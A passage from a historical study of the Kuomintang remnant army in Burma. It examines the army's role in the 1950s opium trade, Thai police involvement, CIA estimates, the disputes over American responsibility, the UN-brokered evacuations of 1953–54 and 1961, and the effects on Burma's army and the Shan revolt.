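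Flights from Taiwan could not have carried enough opium to replace the mules. If each of the thirty supply flights of 1952–53 had carried out as much opium as it brought in supplies, they would have moved about 28 tonnes a year, whereas the CIA estimated that 90 tonnes crossed from Burma into Thailand in 1955. McCoy writes in *The Politics of Heroin in Southeast Asia* that modern aircraft replaced mules in this period, but this is more plausible for the journey from Chiang Mai to Bangkok, for which the Thai police had planes, than for the journey out of the Shan hills.

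### Phao Sriyanon as buyer

Phao had risen through the coup of November 1947, which returned Phibun to power. The coup also strengthened Sarit Thanarat, an army officer. Official salaries were low, and Phao and Sarit each paid their supporters from businesses that their factions controlled.

Opium became worth fighting over because the Thai monopoly was losing its foreign suppliers. Delegates at a United Nations conference in 1946 agreed that exports for non-medical use should end soon, and Iran imposed a temporary ban on production that April. In 1947 Thailand allowed its northern hill farmers to grow poppy. By 1949 most of the monopoly's opium came from Southeast Asia. In 1950 Phao's police surrounded one of Sarit's army convoys near the railway at Lampang and demanded the opium it was carrying. The soldiers threatened to shoot their way through, and the police brought up heavy machine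 guns. After two days Phao and Sarit arrived and escorted the load to Bangkok together.

American aid helped Phao win this contest. From 1951 Sea Supply, the CIA front company in Bangkok, gave his police force boats, aircraft and armoured vehicles. His men also guarded the weapons shipments to Li Mi, so he already had contacts with the army when it had opium to sell. McCoy writes that Phao used these contacts to build a virtual monopoly over Burmese opium exports.

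If a shipment was going abroad, border police escorted the KMT caravan to a police warehouse in Chiang Mai. Guards took the opium to Bangkok by train or police plane and loaded it on coastal boats. The maritime police then escorted the boats to freighters bound for Singapore or Hong Kong. If the opium was for the Thai monopoly, the police staged a battle at the border. The KMT soldiers dropped their loads and ran, and the police claimed a reward worth an eighth of the opium's retail value.

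One of these staged raids went wrong in July 1955. Border police watched KMT soldiers ferry twenty tons of opium across the Mae Sai river at night and attacked when the last bundles were ashore. All the soldiers escaped. Phao requested a reward of $1.2 million for an unnamed informer, then went to the Finance Ministry and signed the cheque himself as deputy minister. He told reporters that the informer had fled the country. The reward was $60 a kilo, almost exactly the border price that year. Phao could therefore have used government money to pay the KMT the full price of the opium, although there is no record of where the money went.

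The press did not believe Phao. He lost his post at the Finance Ministry in August, and in November 1956 Phibun complained publicly that the KMT's opium trading was getting Thailand blamed at the United Nations. Sarit seized power in September 1957, and Phao fled to Switzerland.

The opium market continued after Phao's fall. In late 1958 Sarit's group needed money quickly to buy the loyalty of younger officers. It told mountain traders that it would take all the opium they could supply, and the army used its dry-season exercises to collect the 1959 harvest. Sarit then stopped the army and police from dealing directly. Chinese syndicates in Bangkok took over and paid officials to leave them alone. They already had experience in the trade. In 1956 the CIA had counted about thirty Chinese "opium kings" in Thailand and believed that they financed much of it. Phao's monopoly was probably always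 more secure over transport and protection than over finance.

### What the opium was worth

The CIA memorandum valued Burma's exports to Thailand at each stage of the journey in 1955. Buchanan converts the values into prices per kilo and compares them with 1974 prices from a CIA report.

| Stage | 1955, dollars per kilo | Added since the previous stage | 1974, dollars per kilo |
|---|---|---|---|
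| Farm | 15 | – | 17–18 |
| Kengtung | 44.1 | 29.1 | 35 |
| Thai border | 59.2 | 15.1 | 56 |
| Chiang Mai | 76 | 16.8 | 53 |
| Bangkok | 106 | 30 | 101 |

The CIA's own total gives a border price of $59.0, which makes no practical difference. Opium cost seven times as much in Bangkok as on the farm. Nearly half of that increase came before the border, and the price almost tripled between the farm and Kengtung. The remnant army was well placed to profit because it operated on the part of the route where the price rose fastest.

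The army could earn money from the same opium by trading, taxing or guarding it. If it bought ten tonnes at the farm gate for $150,000 and sold them at the border for $592,000, it would have made $442,000 before the cost of mules, guards, bribes and lost cargo. If it took the ten tonnes as tax, it would have kept the whole $592,000, less the same costs. Taxing instead of buying added about a third to the margin, but most of the money came from getting the opium to the border.

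Guarding paid less but required no capital, since the merchant owned the opium and bore the loss if someone stole it. The clearest price is from about 1970, when, according to McCoy, a government militia in Kengtung charged merchants six dollars a kilo to escort their caravans to the border. Ten tonnes would have brought in $60,000 at that rate, though the rate is only a rough guide to what the KMT could have charged in the 1950s. The army's own tolls on other traders are better documented for the 1960s.

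The best measure of what the soldiers cost is the American subsidy of 1951–52, which came to roughly five dollars a man each month. The margin on ten tonnes of purchased opium, $442,000, equalled almost six months of that subsidy. By 1955 the first evacuation had reduced the force to perhaps 5,000 men, and the same sum would have provided each of them with about seven dollars a month for a year. Neither monthly figure is the full cost of keeping a soldier, because the army took much of its food from villages.

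Opium income could also buy weapons. In 1971 an American M-2 carbine cost $150 on Chiang Mai's black market. At that price, the margin on ten tonnes of opium would have bought nearly 3,000 carbines, almost as many weapons as the Americans are known to have delivered. Prices may have been quite different in 1955, but the comparison shows why an army with access to a border and a buyer for its opium could rearm without a government supplying it. The Thais also paid for opium at the border in gold, which was easy to carry and which almost any arms dealer would accept.

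The CIA figures also set a rough upper limit on the army's income from the Thai trade. If the army had bought all 90 tonnes that crossed the border in 1955 and paid the growers, it would have made about $4 million before expenses. It certainly made less, because merchants, Shan officials and Burmese officers took a share. The army's own officers also kept some of the profit. Cowell, who first visited in 1958, thought the trade earned enough to pay the men, maintain a small army and make its officers rich.

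### How much opium Burma grew

Estimates of the annual crop before the war range from Buchanan's 12.7 tons to McCoy's figure of just under 40. Lintner (2000), in *The Golden Triangle Opium Trade*, suggests perhaps 30 tons, from Kokang and the Wa hills. Buchanan's table gives 150 tons for 1955, while some accounts have the crop reaching 600 tons by the mid-1950s. Measured against Lintner's estimate, the lower figure would mean fivefold growth and the higher one twentyfold.

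Buchanan's 150 tons comes from the CIA, which worked it out from estimates of where the opium went:

- Burma's own users accounted for 30 tons. The agency assumed that there were 60,000 of them and that each used 500 grams a year, as a Thai user did.
- Another 30 tons left by sea from Rangoon.
- The remaining 90 tons went to Thailand. The agency assumed that police there seized a quarter of the opium in transit, which gave a total of 120 tons. It then subtracted about 10 tons from Thailand's own hills and 20 to 25 from Laos.

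The seizure rate is the weakest part of this calculation. A quarter of 120 tons is 30 tons, and Phao's staged seizure in July 1955 would alone account for 20 of them. If the police caught only a tenth of the traffic, the same method would give Burma a crop of about 330 tons. The agency called 150 tons a minimum and listed the lack of an independent estimate as the most serious gap in its intelligence on the trade.

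Even so, 600 tons is too high for Burma's annual opium crop in the mid-1950s. The CIA's estimates of consumption in Burma, Thailand, Indochina, Malaya and Singapore, together with imports into Hong Kong and Macao, add up to about 300 tons, and Iran and India supplied part of that. Burma would have had to grow twice as much opium as the whole region used. Hoarding could explain some of the difference, and a Thai firm once offered to sell 200 tons whose origin it never explained. But farmers close to hunger would not have kept growing hundreds of tons a year for storage. The figure looks more like the crop around 1970, for which Buchanan lists 400 to 600 tons.

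McCoy's late-1950s figures need similar care. *The Politics of Heroin in Southeast Asia* uses U.S. Bureau of Narcotics research to put the combined crop of Burma, Thailand and Laos at about 700 tons by then. The CIA had estimated only 300 tons for the three countries in 1955, so production would have had to more than double in about four years. McCoy also gives 300 to 400 tons for Burma in 1962 and a little over 100 for Thailand. For the total to reach 700 tons, Laos would have had to grow about 200 tons or more, which is above the other estimates for that country.

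Burma's opium crop almost certainly grew several times over between 1939 and 1955, and was probably in the hundreds of tons by the early 1960s. No one measured how much of it the remnant army handled.

### Why the crop grew

According to McCoy, hill farmers could always eat the rice they grew, so they planted poppy on a large scale only when they were sure of selling it. They gained a dependable market in the early 1950s, when the Chinese and Iranian opium that had supplied Southeast Asia's smokers began to disappear. McCoy writes that the KMT also used its American weapons to force villages to grow more poppy.

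The Chinese part of the explanation fits the dates reasonably well. Officials in Baoshan, in western Yunnan, ran campaigns against opium in 1952 and 1954, though they had to repeat them in 1964 and 1965. The CIA believed that China had generally suppressed the trade and that only small amounts still crossed into Burma. The Iranian part fits less well, because Iran's full ban came only in 1956, too late to explain Burma's expansion up to then. Iran grew about 850 tons of opium in 1954 and supplied half the illicit opium in Singapore and Malaya in 1955.

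China's suppression of opium may also have hurt some Burmese growers. The CIA thought that Southeast Asia had a surplus of opium, possibly because growers could no longer sell to China. Cultural Survival's *Indigenous People Mired in "Foreign Mud"* traces the start of poppy growing among Burma's hill peoples to Chinese demand, which supports the idea that this market had mattered. Opium had crossed the border in both directions, so Burmese growers lost buyers as well as competitors when the Communists suppressed the trade. McCoy himself reports that Burmese and Thai opium sold for 25 per cent less than Iranian. Iranian opium contained more morphine, which explains some of the discount, but the low price is still hard to reconcile with a simple shortage.

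Buchanan accepts that demand mattered but argues that it cannot explain where and when farmers changed crops. Production rose in Laos in the early 1940s, about a decade before eastern Burma. In Shan State, it rose in Kokang, the Wa country and the border districts in the early to mid-1950s. Most areas west of the Salween followed only after 1963. If higher prices were the main cause, districts with similar land and access to traders should have responded at about the same time.

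Hill farmers also could not easily respond to prices. Middlemen took most of any increase, and harvesting took many hours of careful work, which families did without hired labour. Cowell found that production among some peoples fell when the price rose, perhaps because a family could then buy the rice it needed with a smaller crop. Later prices support Buchanan's case, since farmers received only two or three dollars more a kilo in 1974 than in 1955, although production had grown enormously.

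Buchanan instead emphasises violence and displacement. The KMT's opium tax forced villages to produce more. Refugees from Yunnan also increased production in Burma. Communist reforms there had targeted landowners, Christians, KMT supporters and opium growers, and those who fled brought the crop with them. Many settled in Kokang and the Wa hills, on soil too poor for rice, and grew poppy to buy food. Other farmers left the valleys because armed groups seized their rice and livestock or forced them to work as porters. They moved to remote slopes where poppy was one of the few crops that would support them.

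Opium suited farmers who might have to flee from soldiers. It was ready to harvest within four months, whereas tea or coffee took years. A family could bury its crop when soldiers approached or take the crop along if they had to flee.

This explains the eastern boom better than price alone does. But Kokang and the Wa country were already growing opium before the war, and the army had good reason to station men where opium was plentiful, so high production may partly explain why the army was there. Flight from the valleys also explains more of the later growth west of the Salween, where farmers were mainly escaping the Tatmadaw.

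In Laos, the French had used both force and demand to increase opium production. In 1940, short of imported opium, they raised the tax in the district of Nong Het from three silver piastres to eight and let people pay in opium. They also handed out seed and offered high prices in places that had not grown poppy before. Production rose from about fifteen tons to forty. The KMT was far more violent, but it would have had little reason to impose its quotas on the villages if Phao and the Bangkok merchants had not been willing to buy tons of opium.

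### Rice receipts and lost support

The army demanded rice as well as opium. According to a CIA report of December 1953 that Buchanan cites, KMT units in the Wa states and around Mong Yang, Mong Yawng and Mong Hsat called headmen together and ordered them to collect rice. The soldiers gave the headmen receipts that the bearer could cash once the Nationalists had defeated the Chinese Communists. By then the army had failed to hold any part of Yunnan, so the receipts were worth almost nothing. The army's buyers sometimes paid cash, but well below the market price.

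Lewis, who watched the effects in Kengtung, wrote in 1957 that districts where the troops operated were getting "poorer and poorer" and that some villages had found it necessary to flee. When a village left, the troops could no longer take opium, rice, porters or guides from it, and their demands then fell on the villages that remained.

Buchanan concludes that the KMT made farmers grow opium but lost popular support through its violence. Shan rebel groups later had trouble persuading farmers to take up poppy in areas without a tradition of growing it. Cowell thought that such groups were usually more restrained where they recruited, since they depended on the people there for food and information. The remnant army also needed local food and information, but it could survive more resentment than a local rebel band because it could get weapons and money from outside and many of its soldiers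 came from Yunnan.

Judging by the price table, seizing the crop seems to have been a poor bargain. The army could have bought ten tonnes of opium at a fair price for $150,000 and still had a margin of $442,000, so seizing it saved only the $150,000. A commander who needed to feed his men before the next caravan reached Thailand might not have had the money to buy opium first. But for an army that hoped to stay for years, the saving was small compared with the loss of the villages' cooperation.

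### The dispute over American responsibility

The army received American weapons and a subsidy, but it had to trade guns for rice, so the CIA was not keeping it fully supplied. CounterPunch overstates the agency's role when it treats the army as virtually a CIA company that the agency armed, fed and paid.

Scott argues that the United States allied with drug traffickers because their income let them fight without much official money. He says this made the troops valuable to the CIA, but he rejects the suggestion that they earned money for the agency. He blames American support for making Southeast Asia the world's main source of opium and heroin.

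Part of Scott's argument depends on a remark by Richard Stilwell, who directed Far East operations for the office that launched Operation Paper. Stilwell said that Li Mi's troops eventually sold "almost a third of the world's opium supply". By the CIA's own figures, this is impossible for the mid-1950s, since Iran alone grew more than five times the agency's minimum estimate for Burma. The claim is more plausible if it refers to illicit opium at the end of the decade. Either way, the remark suggests that a senior official knew the trade was large, though it does not show when he learned this.

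McCoy has no doubt that the CIA knew its allies were trafficking opium, because newspapers were reporting it. He leaves open whether the agency deliberately organised the traffic, but finds that it did nothing to stop the trade or to keep its aid from being used in it. He compares this aid to a burst of foreign investment that starts an economy growing. He blames the CIA, the KMT and Thailand for the disorder in the Shan States after 1958, which also helped the opium trade, and thinks the Thai government probably bears the largest share of the blame.

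Historians who work mainly from diplomatic archives make narrower claims. Kaufman doubts whether Acheson knew of the arms programme, and Gibson and Chen give an early date for its end. Both points make it harder to treat the opium trade as the policy of the whole American government. They help less in judging the CIA, because many records of the office that ran the operation remain closed.

The best-supported charge against the CIA is that it equipped two partners in the opium trade, the army and Phao's police, and kept supporting one of them after their dealings were publicly known. American weapons helped the army grow from a poorly supplied force in 1950 into one that could tax a large part of the eastern hills. The police equipment helped Phao transport the opium the army sold. The evidence that American crews regularly carried opium is weaker, and the evidence that the CIA planned the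 boom is weaker still.

Scott also underrates other causes when he claims that Burma and Thailand became important in the international drug traffic only because of the CIA. By 1949, before Operation Paper began, Thailand's opium monopoly was already buying most of its supply within the region. Refugees from Yunnan would have brought poppy to the Wa hills no matter who supplied the KMT. Without American help, the trade would probably still have grown, but more slowly and with smaller armed groups competing for it.

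The United States had more influence over Phao than over the Kuomintang soldiers in the hills. His police relied on American equipment, and CIA agents worked alongside them until Sarit expelled the agents in 1957. The United States could have made that aid conditional on closing the warehouses in Chiang Mai. Closing them would have deprived the Kuomintang army of its safest route to market.

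## 1953 to 1961: diplomatic pressure, war and two evacuations

### Burma's offensive and the complaint to the United Nations

Until late 1952 Li Mi's army kept mostly to the country east of the Salween. Burma's formal complaint, *Request for the Inclusion of an Additional Item in the Agenda* (United Nations, 1953), describes how the army then crossed the river in three directions. Nearly 1,000 soldiers went south to the Mawchi area and allied with rebels there. Others marched north-west towards Bhamo, and a third force attacked the Shan state of Mong Hsu. *KMT Troops in Burma*, a State Department memorandum (Allison, 1952), reported that about 500 men had moved into the saopha's official residence there and taken over his tax collection.

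The Burmese army went on the offensive in early 1953. *The Dragon on the White Elephant* (Chao, 2026) repeats an estimate that the government had deployed about 80 per cent of its forces against the Nationalists by that year. The offensive made progress west of the Salween. Burmese troops fought the Nationalists near Loikaw in February and retook Mong Hsu on 7 March, according to notes on where soldiers found Ba Maung's captured papers. But Cui writes that the Nationalists defeated the elite units Burma had sent to destroy them, and Li Mi kept his base at Mong Hsat. His army still suffered losses, and in April the U.S. ambassador in Taipei told the State Department that people there blamed them on American interference.

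Burma had broken off relations with Taiwan, so for almost three years it had asked friendly governments, above all the United States, to press Taipei on its behalf. On 25 March 1953 its foreign minister, Sao Hkun Hkio, took the case to the United Nations instead. He put the intruding force at 12,000 men and proposed that the General Assembly ask the Security Council to condemn the Nationalist government for aggression. Taiwan then held China's permanent seat on the Council and could have vetoed any action.

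On 23 April Ba Maung's delegation obtained a milder text, resolution 707. In it the Assembly condemned the presence of "foreign forces" in Burma, without naming the government behind them. It declared that the troops must disarm and either accept internment or leave at once, and it urged all states to stop helping them. Fifty-nine countries voted in favour, none against, and only Taiwan abstained. The Assembly had no means of enforcing the resolution, but Taiwan could not easily ignore it while Beijing was competing for its UN seat.

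### What Washington and Taipei controlled

The State Department had wanted the troops out before Burma complained. Allison argued in a memorandum that they had failed as a guerrilla force in China and that the regular Burmese army was now more useful to the region's defence. He also warned that Chiang Kai-shek might deny controlling them. American diplomats in Taipei and Bangkok thought the soldiers would want cash before agreeing to leave.

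In mid-February 1953 Dulles (1953), the new secretary of state, told the American chargé in Taipei to travel to the south of the island, where Chiang was staying, and obtain immediate orders for a withdrawal. Chiang did not give them. In early March his government offered smaller concessions. It would suspend a monthly subsidy to Li Mi for medical supplies, try to stop private fund-raising for his army, and refuse clearance to supply flights from Taiwan. It would try to persuade Li Mi to stop attacking the Burmese. But before agreeing to move the troops, it wanted a mission to visit them and decide whether they could be moved.

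Rankin (1953), the chargé, explained Taipei's reluctance in a telegram of 9 March. Taipei had maintained for three years that it did not effectively control the army, and a senior official had recently told him this was "85 percent true". The government had kept the relationship vague in the hope of exploiting it later. It expected the Americans to change their minds within a year and support another invasion of Yunnan. It also feared that Chiang would lose face if he ordered the troops out and few of them obeyed.

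That fear makes the official's estimate more believable, since a government sure of its soldiers would not have worried about disobedience. But Taipei could stop the subsidy it was paying and the flights it was clearing, so it had more control over the army's supplies than over its movements.

Washington had similar leverage over Taiwan, which depended on American aid, but was reluctant to use it. A week later Rankin (1953) asked whether he should tell Chiang that refusing might lead the United States to reconsider its whole policy towards the island. The Department replied that he could suggest that defiance would affect future dealings, but not in terms Chiang could take as a threat.

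The ban on flights did not hold completely. That spring Dulles (1953) passed on reports that people in Taiwan were looking for aircraft to supply Li Mi and might commandeer planes from Civil Air Transport. Rankin found that the commandeering claim was speculation, and the foreign minister assured him he would oppose any support. But according to 劉 and 鄒, the last supply flight from Taiwan came on 27 August 1953, more than five months after the promise.

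Taipei was divided. In May the US State Department (1953) summarised reports that the Foreign Ministry wanted the troops withdrawn while other parts of the government, including its Continental Operations Department, wanted to keep supplying them. According to one report, officials hoped to start a Shan revolt and set up a state they could control. The State Department doubted the individual reports but took the opposition to withdrawal seriously. It told its embassy to point out that keeping three or four thousand men in Burma was not worth endangering Taiwan's seat at the United Nations.

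According to the CIA's *Removal of Chinese Nationalist Troops from Burma* (April 1953), Li Mi had received definite orders to withdraw and had invented excuses for not carrying them out. Jones (1953), another American diplomat, met him in Taipei on 29 May and concluded that Li Mi would largely determine the government's position on how to carry out an evacuation. Li Mi said that high blood pressure prevented him from flying to Bangkok for the talks, but Jones thought he looked perfectly healthy.

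### The talks in Bangkok

Burma, Thailand, Taiwan and the United States began meeting in Bangkok in May as a Joint Military Committee. By September they had worked out most of a plan. The Kuomintang soldiers would walk to Tachilek through protected corridors in groups of 500, cross into Thailand and fly to Taiwan. As the soldiers left, Burmese troops would occupy six of the Kuomintang bases, including Mong Hsat.

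Taiwan's delegate then asked the committee to delete the names of the bases from the plan, saying that his government could not establish where the troops were. He had also refused to estimate how many would leave, though he mentioned a figure of 500. The American delegate accused Taiwan of planning a "token evacuation" and trying to keep the bases. Donovan (1953), the ambassador in Bangkok, reported that the embassy had approved the accusation beforehand to make Taipei move faster. The accusation had some effect, and four hours later Taiwan's delegate offered to keep the names of Mong Hsat and one other base in the plan.

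On 17 September Burma demanded that at least 5,000 troops leave within 35 days and the rest within three months. Taiwan refused, and the Burmese walked out. Smith (1953), the acting secretary of state, responded with minimum terms for Taipei. It should order all its troops to leave, get about 2,000 across the border by the end of October, give up the six bases and disown everyone who stayed. This time Washington attached a penalty, warning that if Taiwan refused, the United States could no longer support its position effectively.

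The remaining three governments announced an agreement on 29 October. Taiwan promised to evacuate about 2,000 people, disavow the rest and send them no supplies. Burma stayed off the committee but agreed to a ceasefire. India's delegate to the United Nations, Krishna Menon, pointed out that by promising to end its material support, Taiwan had admitted giving it. Taiwan could meet these commitments and still leave about 10,000 of its soldiers in the hills, since Burma estimated the force at 12,000.

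### The evacuation of 1953 and 1954

The first party to leave consisted of 148 officers and men and two young wives. Time's *Burma Partial Cure* described most of them as fit but lean, though some had malaria, tuberculosis or hookworm. The airlift continued in three phases until May 1954. Ba Maung's delegation gave these figures in Burma's report to the United Nations that September.

| Phase | Soldiers | Dependants | Total |
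|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November–8 December 1953 | 1,810 | 439 | 2,249 |
| 14 February–19 March 1954 | 2,791 | 659 | 3,450 |
| 1–7 May 1954 | 727 | 44 | 771 |
| All three | 5,328 | 1,142 | 6,470 |

Burma complained that the soldiers in the first phase included the sick, the infirm and children in uniform, and that they had handed over only a few ancient, useless weapons. The Americans privately agreed. In the CIA's *Evacuation of Chinese Nationalists from Burma* (1953), a briefing from the start of December, Donovan called the operation a farce and the agency described the surrendered weapons as mostly junk. An American air attaché had seen a new airstrip in territory held by the Nationalists and the Karens. Some evacuees were handing out pamphlets asking people in Burma to co-operate with an anti-Communist force that would stay behind.

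Some of the criticism of the evacuation was exaggerated. A delegate at the United Nations said that the evacuees were mainly women and children, but Burma itself counted only a fifth of those in the first phase as dependants. Burma also reported that soldiers in the second phase gave up a fair quantity of arms and ammunition.

The complaint about non-Chinese evacuees is harder to check. Chao writes that Taipei removed only wounded soldiers, families and local ethnic recruits, but cites a CIA report from April 1953, seven months before anyone left. In its report of that date, the CIA forecast that Taiwan would admit only the Chinese, and estimated that fewer than half the troops in Burma were Chinese, the rest being Shans, Thais, Indians and other groups. If that estimate was right, an army of 12,000 had fewer than 6,000 Chinese soldiers. But more than 5,300 soldiers left, and several thousand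 stayed under Chinese generals, with many Yunnanese in the ranks. Either many local recruits went to Taiwan, as the Burmese suspected, or the CIA had underestimated the number of Chinese.

Many Chinese soldiers did not want to go to Taiwan. In January 1954 Donovan (1954) relayed a Nationalist statement that about 1,000 men had fled to southern Burma during the first phase of the evacuation and joined the Karens. They were Yunnanese and overseas Chinese veterans of the Second World War who hoped to return to their home provinces and thought Taiwan too far away. The group later fell out with the Karens, and some members left in the third phase.

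The second phase started slowly. Burma expected 3,000 people, but only 970 had left by the end of February. In early March the Burmese army advanced into areas where the ceasefire had expired and made some small bombing raids. Smith (1954) warned Burma that the attack could upset a delicate balance at Mong Hsat, where six or seven leaders were trying to persuade three or four others to evacuate. Yet almost 2,500 people left in the next three weeks, more than in the whole first phase. The attack probably persuaded some soldiers that staying would be dangerous.

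Thailand was one of the governments supervising the evacuation, but according to Cui, it objected when it realised in late March that Taiwan meant to take out all the troops. It wanted some of them to stay as a barrier against armed groups from Burma and Laos.

The published totals differ mainly because they include different groups. Burma's figure of 6,470 rises to 6,829 with the 359 prisoners, refugees and dependants it also flew out in April. In October 1954 an American delegate answered Ba Maung's delegation with the Joint Military Committee's count of 5,742 troops and 881 dependants, or 6,623 together. Adding 177 prisoners and 186 refugees brought the committee's total to 6,986. Cui describes 6,568 evacuees as troops, but that number almost certainly includes dependants, because it is close to 6,470 and 6,623, which both count soldiers and their families. The number of soldiers evacuated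 was probably between 5,300 and 5,750.

The number who stayed is less certain. Li Mi announced on 30 May 1954 that he had dissolved his army. The British government told Parliament that he said he had done so because all the troops who obeyed his orders had left (Hansard, 1954). Burma estimated that about 6,000 armed men remained. It seems to have subtracted the evacuees from its original estimate of 12,000, so any error in that figure carried over. Time had put the whole force at 7,000 to 9,000, which would leave fewer than 4,000. Cui's figure of 5,000 is a reasonable middle estimate if it includes local recruits as well as the soldiers from China.

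Burma said in its report that some generals stayed because they had "tasted the fruits of a monopoly in opium". Commanders would lose their opium income if they moved to Taiwan, and because the evacuation was voluntary, those with the most to lose could decline to go.

### Taiwan's support from 1954 to 1960

At first Taiwan seems to have kept its promise to cut off supplies. The CIA's *Li Mi's Forces in Burma* (1954) found no evidence that supplies were going from Taiwan to the army as of 25 January 1954. The Joint Military Committee closed on 1 September, leaving Burma to deal with whoever remained.

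The remaining troops had already begun to reorganise. In June they tried to occupy a valley near Mong Ton, and about 500 men besieged the town of Mong Hkak for twelve days. The Burmese government received reports that anti-Communist Chinese organisations in Singapore and Bangkok had set aside $600,000 to maintain the troops, though it conceded that such reports might be exaggerated. This would have been $100 each for 6,000 men, or about twenty months of the subsidy the Americans had paid in 1951–52.

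Taiwan publicly had nothing to do with the army, but Cui writes that the government secretly kept in touch with it. The troops took a new name, the Yunnan Anti-Communist Volunteer Army, so that they would not look like part of Taiwan's regular forces. Liu Yuanlin, who had commanded in Burma during Li Mi's absences, led the new force.

Taiwan's later shipments are much harder to quantify than those of 1952–53, for which the flights and their cargo are on record. Some supplies were certainly arriving by the end of the decade, because Taiwan halted supplies to the Third and Fifth Armies in 1961, when it withdrew their official designations, and the aircraft that Burma shot down that February was on a supply mission. But the army had survived the years immediately after the first evacuation with little visible help from Taiwan. Opium and local levies must have covered most of its costs, while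 Taiwan supplied official status, a commander and some equipment that the army could not easily obtain locally.

### The Chinese and Burmese campaign of 1960 and 1961

Burma had long feared, with good reason, that Chinese troops sent against the Nationalists would stay. The two countries had never marked out their border, and Beijing rejected the line that Britain had drawn in 1941. Chao describes Chinese troops crossing that line to attack Li Mi's men and remaining on the Burmese side. In 1955 Burmese and Chinese soldiers fought at Huangguoyuan, west of the line, and Beijing agreed to withdraw only if the Burmese army did not move in.

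Burma and China began settling their border in January 1960 and signed a treaty on 1 October. They also agreed that China would help clear the Nationalists, whose forces could have disrupted the surveyors, from the frontier. With a border agreed, Burma could accept Chinese troops on its territory at much less risk.

The PLA crossed into Burma on 12 November 1960. Cui puts its force at 10,000, drawn from the 13th and 14th Armies and three border regiments. The first operation lasted two months and had disappointing results. On 25 January 1961 the PLA attacked again with four regiments. The Nationalists lost 740 soldiers and two division commanders, and the PLA captured a deputy commander. The survivors fled into Laos and northern Thailand.

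The Burmese also advanced, and McCoy writes that the troops who took the Nationalist base at Mong Pa Liao in January found recent American weapons and ammunition there. The discovery renewed Burmese anger at the United States, although the weapons could have reached the base through Taiwan without Washington's approval.

Taiwan tried to supply the army by air during the retreat. On 15 February 1961 a Burmese Sea Fury fighter shot down a four-engined Taiwanese Privateer near Doi Tung. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Consolidated PB4Y-2 Privateer near Doi Tung*, four of the six crew died and two escaped by parachute. Return fire from the Privateer hit the fighter, which also crashed, killing its pilot, Noel Peters.

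The Nationalist leadership learned of the loss from the army itself. In a message of 19 February released by the National Archives (1961), the CIA's representative in Taipei recalled that Chiang Ching-kuo and the chief of the general staff had received the news at the representative's house on the night of the 16th. Taiwan had disowned the troops seven years earlier, but their reports were reaching the president's son within about a day.

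The Americans again asked Chiang Kai-shek to withdraw the troops, and at first he avoided the subject. The foreign minister told the American ambassador that Chiang was busy, according to the notes to Drumright's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Republic of China* (1961). On 24 February, Washington instructed the ambassador to ask again to see Chiang personally.

### The second evacuation

The airlift from northern Thailand began on 17 March, a month after Burma shot down the plane. In 1953 the first evacuees had left almost nine months after Dulles's demand. American pressure was again important, but the army's situation had also changed. In 1953 Li Mi still held Mong Hsat and could delay. By March 1961 the army had lost its bases in Burma, and many of its soldiers were already in Thailand or Laos.

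Cui cites a CIA count of 4,196 people evacuated by 12 April, made up of 3,371 soldiers and 825 dependants. Other accounts put the total at about 4,400, probably because they include people who left after that date. According to Chao, the operation continued until 30 April.

The Third Army, with about 1,400 men, and the Fifth Army, with about 1,800, refused to go and settled in northern Thailand. Adding them to the 3,371 soldiers evacuated and the 740 lost in the fighting gives a rough estimate of 7,300 for the army's strength in late 1960. The figures for the two units may date from later in the 1960s, but the total is well above the estimate of 5,000 for 1954. The army probably grew between the two evacuations, while it was getting far less outside help than in 1951.

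### The growth of the Burmese army

The long campaign changed the Tatmadaw, which had only a few thousand dependable soldiers in early 1949 and around 100,000 soldiers by 1962. Defence took roughly a third of the government's budget in the mid-1950s.

The political scientist Mary Callahan argues in *Making Enemies* (2003) that the Nationalist invasion did much to create this army. The Tatmadaw of 1950 was a loose collection of units whose commanders were used to fighting local rebels in their own way. To fight an opponent with foreign weapons in distant hills, it needed central planning, better training and dependable supply lines. Its failures against Li Mi strengthened the officers who wanted these changes, and they built a professional military organisation that soon became more capable than the civilian parts of the state. In Callahan's account, this helps explain why the army could take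 over the government in 1958 and again in 1962.

Robert Taylor's *Foreign and Domestic Consequences of the KMT Intervention in Burma* (1973) puts more weight on what the government lost. The Nationalists drew troops away from the government's other wars and helped the Karen rebellion continue by allying with it. Taylor also links the affair to Burma's foreign policy, as the government ended its American aid programme in 1953 and had a stronger reason to stay on good terms with Beijing.

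The two arguments are compatible, but the Nationalists cannot account for all of the army's growth. By Buchanan's estimates, Burma's other armed groups had almost four times as many men around 1950 as Li Mi's force had at its peak. The government would have needed a much larger army to defeat these groups even without the Nationalists. The Tatmadaw also kept growing after 1954, when the Nationalists were a smaller threat. The Nationalists influenced the army most in 1951–54, when they gave officers an urgent reason to reorganise and drew a large part of the army into the Shan hills.

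### The Shan revolt

The Burmese army's arrival caused resentment in Shan State, where villagers now had two armies demanding food and porters. In late 1952 the government put much of the state under military administration, which lasted until 1954. The government needed to control roads and villages in the war zone, but military administration also allowed army officers to take over the saophas' work.

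Taylor argues that the Nationalist presence weakened the princes (saophas) and so contributed to the later revolt. Chao traces the revolt more directly to the government's gradual removal of the princes' powers. Young Shan radicals formed an armed group in 1958, and the first fighting with government troops followed in 1959. In April 1959, under Ne Win's military government, the princes formally gave up their hereditary rule.

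The Nationalist presence accounts for the Burmese army's early arrival in Shan State better than it accounts for the end of princely rule. In July 1952, several months before the military administration began, Li Mi's officers were telling the saophas that Rangoon meant to abolish their authority. This was propaganda, but it would have been useless unless the princes found it plausible. The Shans' right to vote on secession also took effect in January 1958, so the dispute over their place in the country would probably have reached a crisis around then even without the Nationalists.

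The Nationalists did make that dispute more dangerous. Their presence gave Rangoon a reason to suspect the saophas of dealing with a foreign army, and it exposed ordinary Shans to Burmese soldiers for years. In November 1959 rebels attacked Tangyan, where Li Mi had stationed troops six years earlier. A revolt over autonomy might still have happened without the Nationalists, but there would probably have been fewer soldiers and guns in the Shan State when it began.

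Further north, Burma gave China the Kachin villages of Hpimaw, Gawlum and Kangfang under the 1960 border treaty, and Chao's Kachin informants remembered widespread anger. The Kachins formed their own rebel army in 1961. The Nationalists played a smaller part here, because Burma had already wanted an agreed border with China before Li Mi's men arrived.

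## 1961 to the 1990s: the units that stayed without Taiwan's support

### The officers who refused to leave

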